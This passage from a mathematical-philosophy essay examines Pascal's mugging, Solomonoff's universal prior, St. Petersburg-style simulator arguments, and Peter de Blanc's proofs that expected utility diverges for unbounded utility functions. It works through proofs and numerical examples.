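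A non-dogmatic prior can plausibly offset the payoffs in the first two rows. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would happily put the probability that a random person controls the simulation below 1 in $10^{18}$, so the reward in Bostrom's dialogue was too small to make Bostrom's point. He also thought it reasonable that a full description of such a being would take more than 332 bits, but nobody could claim that it takes $10^{100}$ bits. In his view, a number must be built by exponentiating at least twice to outgrow the complexity penalty.

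No prior can give every payoff $N$ a probability of at least $1/N$, because probabilities have to add up to no more than 1, whereas 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. Under the universal prior, a typical thousand-digit number $N$ has no description much shorter than its own digits, and its weight is below $1/N$. But the mugger picks one of the rare huge numbers with a short description, and its weight can be far above $1/N$.

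### The slow tail

Let the tail $T(n)$ be the probability, on the universal prior, of a payoff of at least $n$ utils. Let $f$ be any function that a program can compute exactly, that never rises, and that approaches zero as $n$ grows. A short proof shows that $T$ eventually falls more slowly than $f$, however slowly $f$ falls.

1. For each whole number $i$, let $n_i$ be the first number at which $f$ is below $2^{-i}$. A program that knows $i$ can find $n_i$ by calculating $f(1)$, $f(2)$, $f(3)$ and so on until it gets there.
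2. Writing $i$ takes about $\log_2 i$ bits, or $2\log_2 i$ bits with the doubling trick. The complexity of $n_i$ is therefore at most $2\log_2 i$ plus a constant, so the prior probability of a payoff of $n_i$ is at least $C/i^2$ for some positive constant $C$.
3. Take any $n$ that is at least $n_i$ but less than $n_{i+1}$. Then $f(n)$ is below $2^{-i}$. But $n_{i+1}$ is larger than $n$, so its probability counts toward the tail, and $T(n)$ is at least $C/(i+1)^2$.
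4. Therefore

$$\frac{T(n)}{f(n)} > \frac{C \times 2^i}{(i+1)^2},$$

which grows without limit, because $2^i$ outgrows any power of $i$.

The constant $C$ accounts for the improbability of the story about the simulator. Suppose it is $10^{-301{,}030}$, or about a million bits of implausibility, and let $f(n)$ be $1/n$, the rate that would protect Pascal from ever larger promises. Then $n_i$ is $2^i + 1$, and its probability is at least $C/i^2$. The payoff multiplied by its probability passes 1 util when $i$ reaches about 1,000,040, and it roughly doubles with each further step. Such a small $C$ therefore only delays the point at which the payoffs outweigh their improbability.

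Bauwens (2013), in *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness*, states a closely related fact. If a computable series of non-negative terms has a finite sum, the sum of its terms from any point onward is at most a fixed multiple of the universal prior's tail from the same point. So no computable distribution over payoffs has a tail heavier than the universal prior's by more than a constant factor.

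*Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) relates the point at which the tail drops below $2^{-m}$ to the busy beaver function, whose value at $m$ is defined there as the largest number with a complexity of at most $m$ bits. The tail cannot drop below $2^{-m}$ before that number, since the number's own probability is about $2^{-m}$. The busy beaver function outgrows every computable function. A thousand bits are probably enough for a program that prints 3^^^^3, so under the universal prior the probability of a payoff at least that large is at least about 1 in $10^{301}$.

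### Evidence that would persuade Pascal

Someone who has never heard of Kolmogorov complexity may still doubt that her credence in the mugger's promise is as low as 1 in 3^^^3. The argument from hypothetical updates aims to show that her credence is higher, using only Bayes' rule and her own view of what evidence would change her mind.

Yudkowsky describes such a case in *Pascal's Muggle*. The mugger offers to save an enormous number of lives for five dollars, and the victim refuses. A gap edged with blue fire then opens in the sky. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the mugger's offer is genuine, and let $E$ be everything the victim would see. Suppose that after seeing $E$ she would think $H$ at least as likely as not. Then her credence in $H$ before seeing anything must satisfy

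$$P(H) \ge P(H \text{ and } E) = P(H \mid E) \times P(E) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}P(E).$$

So her present credence in the offer is at least half her credence that she will see the evidence. If she gives the burning sky a probability of 1 in a billion, her credence in the offer is at least 1 in 2 billion, which is five million times the figure Pascal gave Bostrom's mugger.

She might reply that a burning sky wouldn't be enough. The mugger can then ask her to imagine more, such as planets that change places while observatories confirm it, or years spent studying the laws of the universe above. But a person can take in only so much evidence. Yudkowsky assumed a megabit of sensory data per second for a century, with an error rate of at least one in a trillion for each bit, and concluded that no such evidence could favor a hypothesis by more than $10^{10^{26}}$ to 1. This limit is higher than necessary,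 since his figures multiply out to about $10^{4 \times 10^{16}}$. If any lifetime of experience could bring her to even odds, her present odds are no worse than 1 to $10^{10^{26}}$. A tower of just five 3s is larger than $10^{10^{26}}$, and 3^^^3 is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s.

The weak point is the claim that some evidence would persuade her. A burning sky is good evidence that the mugger has strange powers, but it barely helps her tell whether he can save 3^^^3 people or only a billion. The victim in Yudkowsky's story accepts that the mugger may control the simulation but still refuses to believe the number. Bayes' rule allows this if her prior for the number was low enough.

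However, evidence for a large number can also come from a successful theory, which is much harder to distrust than a mugger's claim. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. If they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create about $10^{10^{100}}$ people. Someone who can never believe that so many lives depend on what we do now has to reject the equations, however well they fit.

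### The limits of persuasion

Nobody with coherent probabilities can be open to persuasion about payoffs of every size. Suppose that for every number $N$, some evidence Pascal could gather in his lifetime would bring him to even odds that a payoff of at least $N$ is available. Suppose also that no such evidence favors any hypothesis by more than $R$ to 1. Then his prior odds on a payoff of at least $N$ must be at least 1 to $R$, however large $N$ is. But if all payoffs are finite, the probability of a payoff of at least $N$ must approach zero as $N$ grows, because the probabilities of the individual payoffs add up to no more than 1. So for payoffs above some size, no evidence he could gather would bring him to even odds.

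This is true even of someone who uses the universal prior. With $R$ at $10^{10^{26}}$, her limit lies beyond roughly the largest number that a program of $3 \times 10^{26}$ bits can print, so it does not stop her from believing in 3^^^3. But because she has a limit, the argument from hypothetical updates cannot establish non-dogmatism in the strong sense. A prior could match the universal prior up to 3^^^^3 and then fall as $1/n^3$. Its expected payoff would be finite, though absurdly large. Someone who held it could still be open to persuasion about 3^^^3 lives, and she would still lose her wallet to the mugger.

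Yudkowsky replies that a mugger has to show him the evidence, not just ask him to imagine it. If the sky really opened, he would conclude that he had been wrong to assign such a tiny prior and would start again, rather than just update on what he saw. He admits that this is incoherent by Bayesian standards, but thinks it is acceptable for a reasoner with limited computing power. He compares it to giving a theorem a probability of 50 percent and then, after seeing a helpful lemma, giving 90 percent to the theorem and the lemma together. A conjunction cannot be more probable than one of its parts, but seeing the lemma made him realize what his axioms had implied all along.

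This describes real people well. It is less convincing as a reason to keep the wallet, because someone who already expects that she would find her prior too low has some reason to raise it now. It also doesn't help an ideal reasoner, who has worked out all the consequences of her beliefs in advance.

### Who has reason to accept the floor

The best reason to adopt a prior with a computable floor is that it makes learning fast. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) describes Solomonoff's central result, that the universal prior's predictions converge rapidly to the correct probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. An agent with this prior doesn't have to know in advance what kind of world she is in.

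But convergence alone does not require a floor. The standard proof works for any prior that gives the true hypothesis a positive weight $w$, and it limits the expected total of the squared prediction errors to the natural logarithm of $1/w$. For a hypothesis of 1,000,000 bits under the universal prior, this limit is about 693,000. If the agent gives that hypothesis a weight of 1/3^^^3 because it involves so many people, she will still learn the truth eventually, but the limit on her errors becomes a tower of 3s more than seven trillion levels high. The floor guarantees that her speed of learning depends on how complicated the world is, not on how much is at stake. This is attractive because it is hard to see why a simple law of nature should be harder to discover when more lives depend on it.

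No actual person or computer has a prior like this, at least over payoffs. The argument that ruled out a floor for the probabilities $2^{-n}$ applies to any probabilities for payoffs that add up to 1 and that a program can calculate. The program could add them up until the remainder was smaller than the floor for descriptions of $L$ bits, which would again give an impossible limit on the numbers that short programs can print. So the strong sense applies to people who treat Solomonoff's prior as the ideal their beliefs should approximate, but not to everyone who declines to assign probability zero or to everyone with an unbounded utility function. LessWrong's overview of Pascal's mugging warns that readers sometimes misread de Blanc's result as showing that all unbounded utility functions are inconsistent.

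In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) himself lists a smaller set of hypotheses as one possible way out: "perhaps not all computable environments should be considered." An obvious objection is that we would be choosing our beliefs to suit our decisions. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that our preference for simple hypotheses is no better justified. Someone who starts out treating all sequences of 100 coin tosses as equally likely must still give the last toss a 50 percent chance of heads after seeing 99 heads in a row. To learn anything, she has to favor some sequences from the start, and she can't justify that choice by experience without circularity. If we may assume simplicity because we could not get by without it, perhaps we may also assume modest payoffs for that reason.

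The comparison does show that the universal prior rests on a choice, so its slow tail doesn't follow from the evidence alone. But as one commenter answered, usefulness alone doesn't single out a preference for simplicity. We could learn nearly as well by favoring simple hypotheses in general and making an exception for one complicated hypothesis we happen to like. A prior that makes an exception against large payoffs will look just as arbitrary unless there is some further reason for it.

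An agent who chooses such a prior can still revise it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* suggested that an agent with unbounded utility could keep to a family of priors in which extreme outcomes are unlikely enough, and still mix finitely many of them or update on evidence. When no utility is negative, it is easy to check that both operations keep expected utility finite. If two priors have finite expected utilities, so does any weighted average of them. Updating on evidence $E$ multiplies an expected utility by at most $1/P(E)$, so no evidence to which the agent gave a positive probability can make it infinite.

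An infinite mixture of priors can have infinite expected utility even if every prior in it has finite expected utility. For each positive integer $k$, take a prior that is certain of a payoff of $2^k$ utils, and give it a weight of $1/2^k$. The resulting mixture is the St. Petersburg game. The universal prior is also an infinite mixture. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* constructs it by picking a program at random from all possible randomized programs and running it. One of those programs simulates the St. Petersburg game and prints the prize.

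## The simulator that runs a St. Petersburg game

Suppose that our world is a simulation, and that whoever runs it will settle how well things go for us by playing a St. Petersburg game and giving us the prize in utils. Nobody asks for a wallet or promises anything. The argument only needs this story to be possible:

1. A simulator might run our world and draw our payoff from a St. Petersburg game.
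2. A non-dogmatic agent gives this some probability $q$ above zero.
3. The game has infinite expected utility, and any positive $q$ times infinity is infinite.
4. Whatever the agent does, $q$ stays above zero.
5. Therefore every act has infinite expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hájek and Smithson called the St. Petersburg game "contagious" because any option with some chance of leading to the game, however small, also has infinite expected utility.

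This result doesn't require multiplying by infinity. Let $r$ be what all other possibilities contribute to the agent's expected utility, and suppose $r$ is finite. A game that stops after $n$ tosses is worth $n$ utils, and the full game is better than that, so her expected utility is at least $qn + r$ for every $n$. If $q$ is $10^{-20}$ and $r$ is minus a million utils, setting $n$ to $10^{27}$ gives a lower bound of 9 million utils, and we can raise this bound without limit by increasing $n$.

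The assumption that $r$ is finite matters because someone who also gives some probability to a simulator who takes the same amounts away from us has to subtract infinity from infinity, which is undefined. This is why the expected utility of every policy is undefined in de Blanc's 2009 theorem.

The argument requires the prior to be non-dogmatic only in the weak sense, but about chance processes as well as payoffs. The prior that gives a payoff of $n$ utils the probability $2^{-n}$ doesn't rule out any payoff, but it gives the St. Petersburg game itself a probability of exactly zero. This violates regularity as philosophers usually define it, because "our payoff comes from a St. Petersburg game" could be true.

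### Why no act escapes

Step 4 parallels a well-known objection to Pascal's wager. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) argues that a plan to believe in God only if a coin lands heads still has infinite expected utility. The same is true at worse odds, such as believing only if a lottery ticket wins or a meteor tunnels through a mountain.

Hájek then makes the argument without coins or lottery tickets. Someone who goes for a beer to avoid thinking about the wager may still end up believing in God, and so may someone who worships the devil. If the probability of coming to believe is above zero in both cases, drinking beer and worshipping the devil have the same infinite expected utility as belief. Regularity guarantees that these probabilities are above zero, and Hájek remarks that "undogmatic" would be a more evocative name for it. But he doesn't need regularity, since it is enough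 that people do sometimes change their minds.

This step is easier with the simulator than with Hájek's drinker, who has to become a believer at some point to get the reward, because a simulator might run the game whatever anyone in the simulation does. An act would bring $q$ down to zero only if it made it certain that there is no such simulator. Some acts may make the game more likely than others, perhaps because the simulator likes generous people, but $10^{-20}$ times infinity is no smaller than $10^{-10}$ times infinity. Expected utility therefore cannot rank the acts.

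### Games that stop

The plain St. Petersburg game has surprisingly little effect on expected utility if it has a cut-off. Suppose again that $q$ is $10^{-20}$, and that the simulator stops after 200 doublings and awards nothing if no heads has come up. The top prize is about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ utils, but the whole game is worth only 200 utils, so it adds just $2 \times 10^{-18}$ utils to the expected utility of an act. The game would have to allow $10^{20}$ tosses to add a single util.

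The result is different when prizes grow faster than doubling. The table compares three games. In the last game, the prizes are towers of 10s, so the first three prizes are 10, $10^{10}$ and $10^{10^{10}}$ utils. The final column uses a $q$ of about $10^{-301{,}030}$, the weight of a hypothesis that takes a million bits to describe.

| Prize if the first heads comes on toss $k$ | What 200 tosses add at $q = 10^{-20}$ | Tosses needed to add 1 util at $q = 10^{-20}$ | Tosses needed at $q = 10^{-301{,}030}$ |
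|---|---|---|---|
| $2^k$ | $2 \times 10^{-18}$ utils | $10^{20}$ | about $10^{301{,}030}$ |
| $4^k$ | about $3 \times 10^{40}$ utils | 66 | about a million |
| 10^^k | more than 10^^199 utils | 3 | 3 |

So the plain game matters in practice only if it has no cut-off or an extremely distant one. But if the payoffs are towers of 10s, even a simulator who never tosses the coin more than three times can outweigh everything on Earth. The expected utility of that game is finite, and the agent faces the same problem as Pascal with the mugger. An objection that rules out only the endless game therefore solves only part of the problem.

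### A program that searches for good outcomes

The universal prior gives positive weight to a program that plays the St. Petersburg game and prints the prize, but a printed number has no value to the agent. The simulator has to produce an outcome worth at least $2^k$ utils to this particular agent.

In the comments on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, one reader proposed accepting any utility function whose expected utility is finite under the universal prior. Another replied that the only computable functions to pass this test would be the bounded ones, and sketched a program to show why. It works like this:

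1. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and let $k$ be the number of tosses. The target is $2^k$ utils.
2. Go through all possible outcomes in order, calculating the agent's utility for each.
3. Stop at the first outcome worth at least $2^k$ utils, and make it happen.

The search always ends because, for any target, an agent with unbounded utility has some outcome that is good enough. The search may take an extremely long time, but that doesn't lower the program's weight. Menger's proof used the fact that a suitable prize exists for every $k$, and this program finds that prize.

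The program has to contain the agent's utility function. If writing down everything she values takes 10 million bits and the rest of the program is negligible, the program's weight is about $10^{-3{,}010{,}300}$, which is tiny but still a positive $q$. The search requires a utility function that a program can calculate. For such functions, de Blanc had already proved the general result that expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded.

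A program could have the number $k$ written into it instead of using the coin. This takes about $2\log_2 k$ bits and so divides the weight by about $k^2$. The coin divides it by $2^k$, which is far more when $k$ is large. An agent who refuses to believe in chance processes, but keeps all the other computable hypotheses, therefore gets a sum that diverges even faster.

### Hänni's program

A program that goes straight to a wonderful outcome doesn't fit the evidence, since the agent remembers an ordinary life. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished note by Kaarel Hänni, avoids this problem by using a program for the universe that contains a copy of every observation the agent has made so far. The program plays these back, then simulates one long happy human life m^^^m times, where $m$ is a number written into the program.

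Since the program copies the past, no past observation can count against it. Hänni assumes that utility is proportional to the number of lives, even if the lives are identical. Setting $m$ to 1 gives one life, setting it to 2 gives four, and setting it to 3 gives 3^^^3.

Everything in the program except $m$ has some fixed length of $C$ bits. Hänni adds $\log_2 m$ bits for $m$ itself, which gives a weight of $2^{-C}/m$. This is slightly too generous, because weights that fall as $1/m$ have no finite sum. The computer also has to be told where the digits of $m$ end, and with the doubling trick the weight becomes roughly $2^{-C}/m^2$. Each value of $m$ then contributes about

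$$\frac{2^{-C}}{m^2} \times (m \uparrow\uparrow\uparrow m)$$

happy lives to the expectation. The terms still grow without limit, so Hänni's conclusion stands.

$C$ is enormous because the program has to store a lifetime of experience. At the megabit per second that Yudkowsky assumed, a century takes about $3 \times 10^{15}$ bits, which gives the program a weight of very roughly 1 in $10^{10^{15}}$. Every further second adds a million bits to Hänni's program and halves its weight a million times. Ordinary physics explains the same observations with a much shorter program, so the agent will give it nearly all her credence. But even 3^^^3 lives, the number for $m = 3$, far more than make up for the simulator's small weight, and the sum stays infinite after any finite number of halvings.

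Nothing the agent does affects how many lives the program runs, so it contributes the same infinite amount to every act.

One of Hänni's own doubts is about the workspace where the program calculates m^^^m. It is supposed to be outside the real universe, which he admits is a "potentially weird metaphysical claim". He thinks the argument doesn't need this claim, because calculating a large number shouldn't make a universe much better or worse, and that seems right.

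Running an identical life again may not add as much value as running it the first time. Hänni responds by replacing the repeated lives with a search for universes that are good by the agent's own standards. But if the program has to simulate a universe to find out how good it is, it will create a great deal of suffering during the search. To avoid this, it would need a way to prove that a universe is good without running it, which Hänni leaves open. The suffering might well make the expected value infinitely bad or undefined instead of infinitely good, but it is hard to see how it would make it finite.

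### Accepting every prize but not the game

An agent can reject the game and still consider every prize possible. Suppose she gives a payoff of $2^k$ utils the probability $3/4^k$. These probabilities add up to 1, none of them is zero, and the expected payoff is 3 utils.

Her credence in the full St. Petersburg game has to be exactly zero. If it were even $10^{-20}$, she would have to give a payoff of $2^k$ a probability of at least $10^{-20}/2^k$, and from the 69th prize onward her actual probabilities are lower than that. A credence of zero is coherent because, for every $n$, she may still think it possible that the simulator can pay $2^n$ utils, with a probability that approaches zero as $n$ grows. A simulator who can pay every prize can pay each one, so the probability of such a simulator is no higher than any of these probabilities and must be zero.

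The usual objection to zero credence, that no evidence can ever correct it, may not matter much here. Suppose the simulator plays a million rounds in front of her. The longest run will probably be about 20 tosses, which fits a game that stops after 1,000 tosses just as well as it fits the St. Petersburg game. She can explain any finite record by a game with a cut-off, so no such record will ever prove her wrong.

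But the game with a cut-off takes longer to describe. Someone who normally prefers simpler hypotheses would have to make an exception and give the simplest one zero probability, while accepting endless versions with an extra rule. She would also have the harder task of explaining why the cut-off is likely to come early.

### Simulators with limited resources

Jeffrey objects that the bank's funds are limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the bank can wait to raise the money until the coin has landed heads, when the debt is some finite amount. Similarly, the simulator needs only a computer that it can always extend, not an infinite one.

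Brito objected in 1975 that the tossing might take too long. The encyclopedia suggests making each toss in half the time of the one before, so that any number of them fits into an hour, or replacing the coin with a single dart thrown at a line. Landing in the first half of the line counts as heads on the first toss, landing in the next quarter counts as heads on the second, and so on. A simulator could solve the problem more easily by pausing our world while it tosses the coin, and we would never notice the pause.

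It is still a lot to assume that a computer can grow forever, but the expected value can be infinite without that assumption. A machine with a fixed number of possible states can produce only finitely many outcomes, one of which must be the best, but the agent doesn't know how large the machine is. Suppose she is certain that every simulator has a limit of $N$ tosses, for some finite $N$, so that its game is worth $N$ utils. If a limit of $N$ has probability $1/(N(N+1))$, the expected value is infinite, as it was for payoffs with those probabilities, even though every possible simulator is finite and every possible game stops. To avoid this, she has to reject unlimited simulators and also believe that the probabilities of higher limits fall quickly. Under the universal prior they do not, because a few characters are enough to set the limit at 3^^^3.

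### A dispute about certainty

In July 2026, Michael St Jules and Vasco Grilo argued on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether anyone can be certain that value does not follow a distribution like this. St Jules brought up the St. Petersburg game in a comment on Grilo's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2026), a post about the philosopher Adam Elga's argument that rational credences must be exact numbers. Grilo answered that he rejects infinite worlds.

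St Jules pointed out that the St. Petersburg game doesn't need a simulator. It is enough that there are infinitely many ways the world could be, and that we can't be completely certain of any finite upper limit on our impact. Grilo agreed that there is no such limit, but he compared impact to a normal distribution, which has no upper limit but has a finite mean. He is right that the lack of a limit doesn't by itself make the expected impact infinite.

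St Jules then asked how Grilo could be 100 percent confident in the normal distribution, or in any other with a finite average. The true distribution might be a mixture, with a one-in-a-million chance that the value comes from something like a St. Petersburg game. If Grilo gives that any positive probability, his expectation is infinite.

Grilo mainly answered that such hypotheses are untestable. He first made this point about actual infinities. After St Jules repeated that every payoff in the game is finite, Grilo accepted that the problem requires only an infinite expectation and extended his objection to infinite expectations. He argued that distributions with finite expectations could explain all the evidence anyone could ever gather, so there is "exactly 0 empirical evidence" for those with infinite expectations. In August he added Hitchens's razor, the maxim that what is asserted without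 evidence can be dismissed without evidence.

The record of a million coin games supports Grilo's claim about the evidence, but his conclusion doesn't follow. If no observation can tell the two kinds of distribution apart, then no observation favors the finite kind either, and St Jules asked why it should get all the credence. Hitchens's razor doesn't help much, because a probability of 1 in $10^{1{,}000}$ counts as dismissing a claim in ordinary life but is still enough to make the expectation infinite. Grilo needs a probability of exactly zero, and he has no evidence for that certainty either.

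Grilo also objected that the argument proves too much. We could suspect that any quantity follows such a mixture, and then every quantity would have an infinite or undefined expectation. St Jules accepted this. He thought we should look for a better way to make decisions, such as ignoring very small probabilities or bounding utility, rather than deny that such distributions are possible.

Grilo's point is less damaging than it looks. Suppose we give a one-in-a-million chance to the hypothesis that a coin game decides the height of the next person to walk in. That person's expected height is then infinite, which is very odd, but their median height hardly changes, and neither does the chance that they will fit through the door. We can stop using the average. An agent who maximizes expected utility can't, because under her theory the average alone determines what she should choose.

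St Jules also argued that Grilo's reasoning conflicts with Occam's razor, since it would give zero probability to simple hypotheses such as photons having exactly zero mass. Grilo accepted this implication. He said that infinitely many tiny masses would explain the same data, so no exact value deserves a positive probability, and neither does any exact law of physics.

This position is consistent, but it doesn't keep his expectations finite. Suppose the probability of a payoff of $n$ utils is proportional to $1/n^a$, with $a$ unknown. The expected payoff is finite if $a$ is greater than 2 and infinite otherwise. Someone who follows Grilo might rule out every exponent up to 2 and spread her credence evenly between 2 and 3, so that no exact value has a positive probability. Every distribution she considers possible then has a finite expectation. But the expectation is about 6.8 utils if $a$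 is 2.1, about 61 if it is 2.01, and about 609 if it is 2.001. Each time the exponent gets ten times closer to 2, the expected payoff is about ten times larger and the range of exponents ten times narrower. The exponents from 2.01 to 2.1 therefore add roughly 1.4 utils to her overall expectation, those from 2.001 to 2.01 add about 1.4 more, and so on forever, like the rows of the St. Petersburg game. The total is finite only if her credence falls quickly enough as the exponent approaches 2, and Grilo's argument about evidence gives her no reason to think it should.

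## De Blanc's proofs that expected utility diverges

Peter de Blanc's 2007 theorem shows that an agent whose prior has a computable floor cannot solve the problem by dealing with these stories one at a time, making one exception for the St. Petersburg game and another for Hänni's program. The theorem covers every utility function that grows without limit in a way that a program can check, and it does not involve simulators.

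### Numbered buttons

De Blanc models the world as an unknown function that takes a whole number and returns a whole number. Picture a machine with infinitely many numbered buttons, each of which always produces the same outcome. The outcomes have numbers too. The agent has pressed finitely many buttons and is now considering button $k$, which she has never pressed. Each of her hypotheses $f$ says what every button does, so the expected utility of pressing $k$ is

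$$EU(k) = \sum_{f} P(f)\,U(f(k)).$$

The theorem needs three assumptions:

1. Every computable function that matches the buttons pressed so far has a positive probability. She may consider uncomputable functions as well.
2. These probabilities have a computable floor, which a program works out from each hypothesis's number on a standard list of all programs.
3. The absolute value of her utility is never smaller than that of some unbounded function that a program can calculate. Her utility function itself may be uncomputable.

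De Blanc proves that infinitely many terms of the sum then have an absolute value of at least 1. The terms of a convergent series must approach zero, so this series cannot converge.

Reordering the terms of de Blanc's series doesn't make it converge, because infinitely many of them have size 1 or more. Some other series do converge, but to a sum that depends on the order. The LessWrong post *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* gives the example of outcomes with probabilities $1/2^n$ and utilities $(-2)^n/n$. The terms are −1, 1/2, −1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to about −0.69 in that order, but to 0 if four positive terms follow each negative one. An agent with these beliefs could at least get an answer by choosing an order.

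According to the paper's abstract, the expected utility of "any input" is undefined, but the proof covers only untested buttons. If the agent has already pressed a button, she knows what it does, so the button's expected utility is the utility of that outcome.

### The busy beaver function

The proof uses a function that grows faster than any function a program can compute. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the best-known such function in 1962. According to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), he wanted "some very simple instances of non-computable functions".

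In Radó's busy beaver game, players design Turing machines, which are very simple computers that read and write marks on an endless tape. A machine with $n$ states follows a table of rules with $n$ rows. It starts on a blank tape and must eventually stop. The machine that leaves the most marks wins.

For one to four states, the winning scores are 1, 4, 6 and 13. For five states, the score is 4,098. *Analysing Busy Beaver Machines (Or How to Find Ossified Ocelots)* (2026) reports that an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge verified this long-standing conjecture. Nobody knows the score for six states. The collaboration's page *BB(6)* gives a lower bound of 10^^(10^^(10^^8)), from June 2025. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), even the 2022 record was so large that carving a digit into every atom in the cosmos would not make measurable progress toward writing it down.

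The reason no program can calculate such a function is easiest to see if the goal of the game is instead to run for the most steps before stopping. Suppose a program could calculate the record for $n$ states. We could then find out whether a given $n$-state machine ever stops by running it for that many steps, since a machine that was still running would never stop. But Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every machine.

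De Blanc's function $B(n)$ uses ordinary programs. It is the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs on the list prints when given the input $k$, ignoring those that never finish. For any computable function $f$, $B(n)$ is larger than $f(n)$ for infinitely many $n$.

To prove this, suppose $B(n)$ were larger than $f(n)$ only finitely often. Adding a large enough constant to $f$ would give a computable function $F$ that is larger than $B$ everywhere. By Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem, a program can find its own number on the list and calculate with it. So some program, number $m$, prints $F(m)$. It is one of the first $m$ programs, so $B(m)$ is at least $F(m)$, which contradicts the choice of $F$.

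### Turning programs into hypotheses

De Blanc now turns program $n$ into a hypothesis about the buttons. Let $G(n)$ be the number of a new program that works like this:

1. For a button the agent has already pressed, return the outcome she saw.
2. For any other button, run program $n$ on the input $k$ until it prints a number $M$.
3. Go through the outcomes in order until one of them has a utility whose absolute value is certain to be at least $M$, and return that outcome.

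The first instruction makes the hypothesis fit everything the agent has seen. The search in the last instruction always ends because her utility is unbounded. Therefore, if program $n$ prints $M$, button $k$ is worth at least $M$ utils, or at most $-M$, under the hypothesis.

Let $g$ be the floor, and let $q(n)$ be the largest of the numbers $1/g(G(1)), \ldots, 1/g(G(n))$, rounded up. A program can calculate $q$, so $B(n)$ is larger than $q(n)$ for infinitely many $n$. For each such $n$, let $r$ be the record holder, the program among the first $n$ that prints $B(n)$, and let $f_r$ be the hypothesis made from it. Then

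$$|U(f_r(k))| \;\ge\; B(n) \;\ge\; q(n) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{g(G(r))} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{P(f_r)}.$$

Multiplying the first and last expressions by $P(f_r)$ shows that this hypothesis contributes a term of size at least 1. One program may hold the record for many values of $n$, but $B$ grows without limit, so new record holders keep appearing. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute such terms.

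The published proof needs a small repair. If program $n$ never prints anything, $G(n)$ doesn't describe a complete hypothesis, and the assumptions allow the floor to return zero for it. Calculating $q$ would then require dividing by zero. The calculation can skip these cases because a record holder always prints a number.

The terms also grow without limit. If $q$ is computable, so is $2^n q(n)$, and $B$ exceeds that infinitely often too.

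In his 2009 paper, de Blanc gives a sample prior in which the floor for program number $i$ is $2^{-i}$. This floor falls much faster than the universal prior does, because a 1,000-bit program can have a number near $2^{1{,}000}$. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints 3^^^^3 and turning it into a hypothesis adds 10,000 bits. The hypothesis then has a number of about $2^{11{,}000}$, so its floor is roughly 1 in $10^{10^{3{,}311}}$. A payoff of 3^^^^3 utils easily makes up for such a low probability.

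An ordinary fast-growing function would therefore be enough to outweigh this particular floor. De Blanc uses $B$ because it outweighs every computable floor, including any that shrinks faster than towers of exponents grow.

The recursion theorem also gives a shorter proof, because it allows a program to find its own number $i$. The program can then calculate its own floor $g(i)$ and assign button $k$ an outcome whose utility is at least $m/g(i)$ in absolute value. If it also repeats the outcomes the agent has seen, it is one of the hypotheses she has to consider. Its probability is at least $g(i)$, so its term is at least $m$ in absolute value, and $m$ can be any number. Hiller and Hasan's mugger used the same method when he asked Pascal for a formula and then arranged an offer to beat it, but this proof needs no mugger because some hypothesis already does the calculation.

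### An agent that keeps acting

In 2009 de Blanc extended the result to an agent that acts and perceives repeatedly, like AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that uses a version of Solomonoff's prior. In each cycle the agent outputs an action and receives a perception, which may depend on all its actions so far. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened. The agent's utility depends on the entire infinite sequence of perceptions.

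No program can read an endless sequence, so de Blanc's definition relies on what can be computed from its beginning. A utility function is "computably unbounded from above" if some program can read the beginning of a sequence and compute a minimum utility that holds however the sequence continues, and if, for any number, some beginning has a computed minimum above it. The program may run forever on some beginnings, but a search can still find one with a high enough minimum by working on all the candidates in turn, a few steps at a time.

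The proof then builds environments that first repeat what the agent has already perceived, then continue with a sequence whose guarantee is at least as large as the number some program prints, and then show the same dull perception forever. The agent's actions make no difference in these environments, so each environment is worth the same under every policy. Because the environments copy the past, as Hänni's program does, past evidence can't count against them. The comparison with $B$ then works as before.

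If utility is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of every policy is either plus infinity or undefined. It is plus infinity if utility is bounded from below, because the negative terms then have a finite sum. If utility is computably unbounded from below, expected utility is minus infinity or undefined. If utility is computably unbounded in both directions, expected utility is undefined. These results still hold after any finite number of cycles. They also close the gap in the 2007 theorem, because repeating an old action never guarantees an old result.

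The theorem does not apply to AIXI in its standard form, because the agent's utility is bounded. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes the agent as multiplying each reward by a discount factor and adding up the results, where the factors have a finite sum. If no reward is larger than 1 and the factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total can never exceed 1. The problem arises when someone replaces these rewards with an unbounded utility function.

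### Caring about more than perceptions

De Blanc thought his most questionable assumption was that utility depends only on perceptions. He compared it to assuming that a person cares about "his or her perception of his or her family and friends" and not about the people themselves. If the agent cares about the world itself, the theorem doesn't apply as it stands, though de Blanc thought the argument might generalize.

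It is possible for many such agents. The proof needs only a method for writing down, for every number $m$, a hypothesis that fits the evidence and guarantees at least $m$ utils whatever the agent does. Hänni's program provides such a method for someone who values each happy life equally. His note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, presents the argument partly as an attempt to avoid de Blanc's assumption.

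The LessWrong post *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* changes AIXI so that utility depends on the program that runs the world and on the agent's actions. Such an agent has no reason to feed itself pleasant images, because it values what the program does, not what its sensors report. This is an improvement, but it doesn't make the sum converge. The post notes that an unbounded utility function might cause trouble here and assumes a bounded one after that.

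### Leaving out hypotheses

In 2011 another LessWrong post, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, tried to refute the theorem. It lists possible worlds 1, 2, 3 and so on, gives world $i$ the probability $3/4^i$, and makes no outcome in world $i$ worth more than $2^i$ utils. The expected utility is then at most

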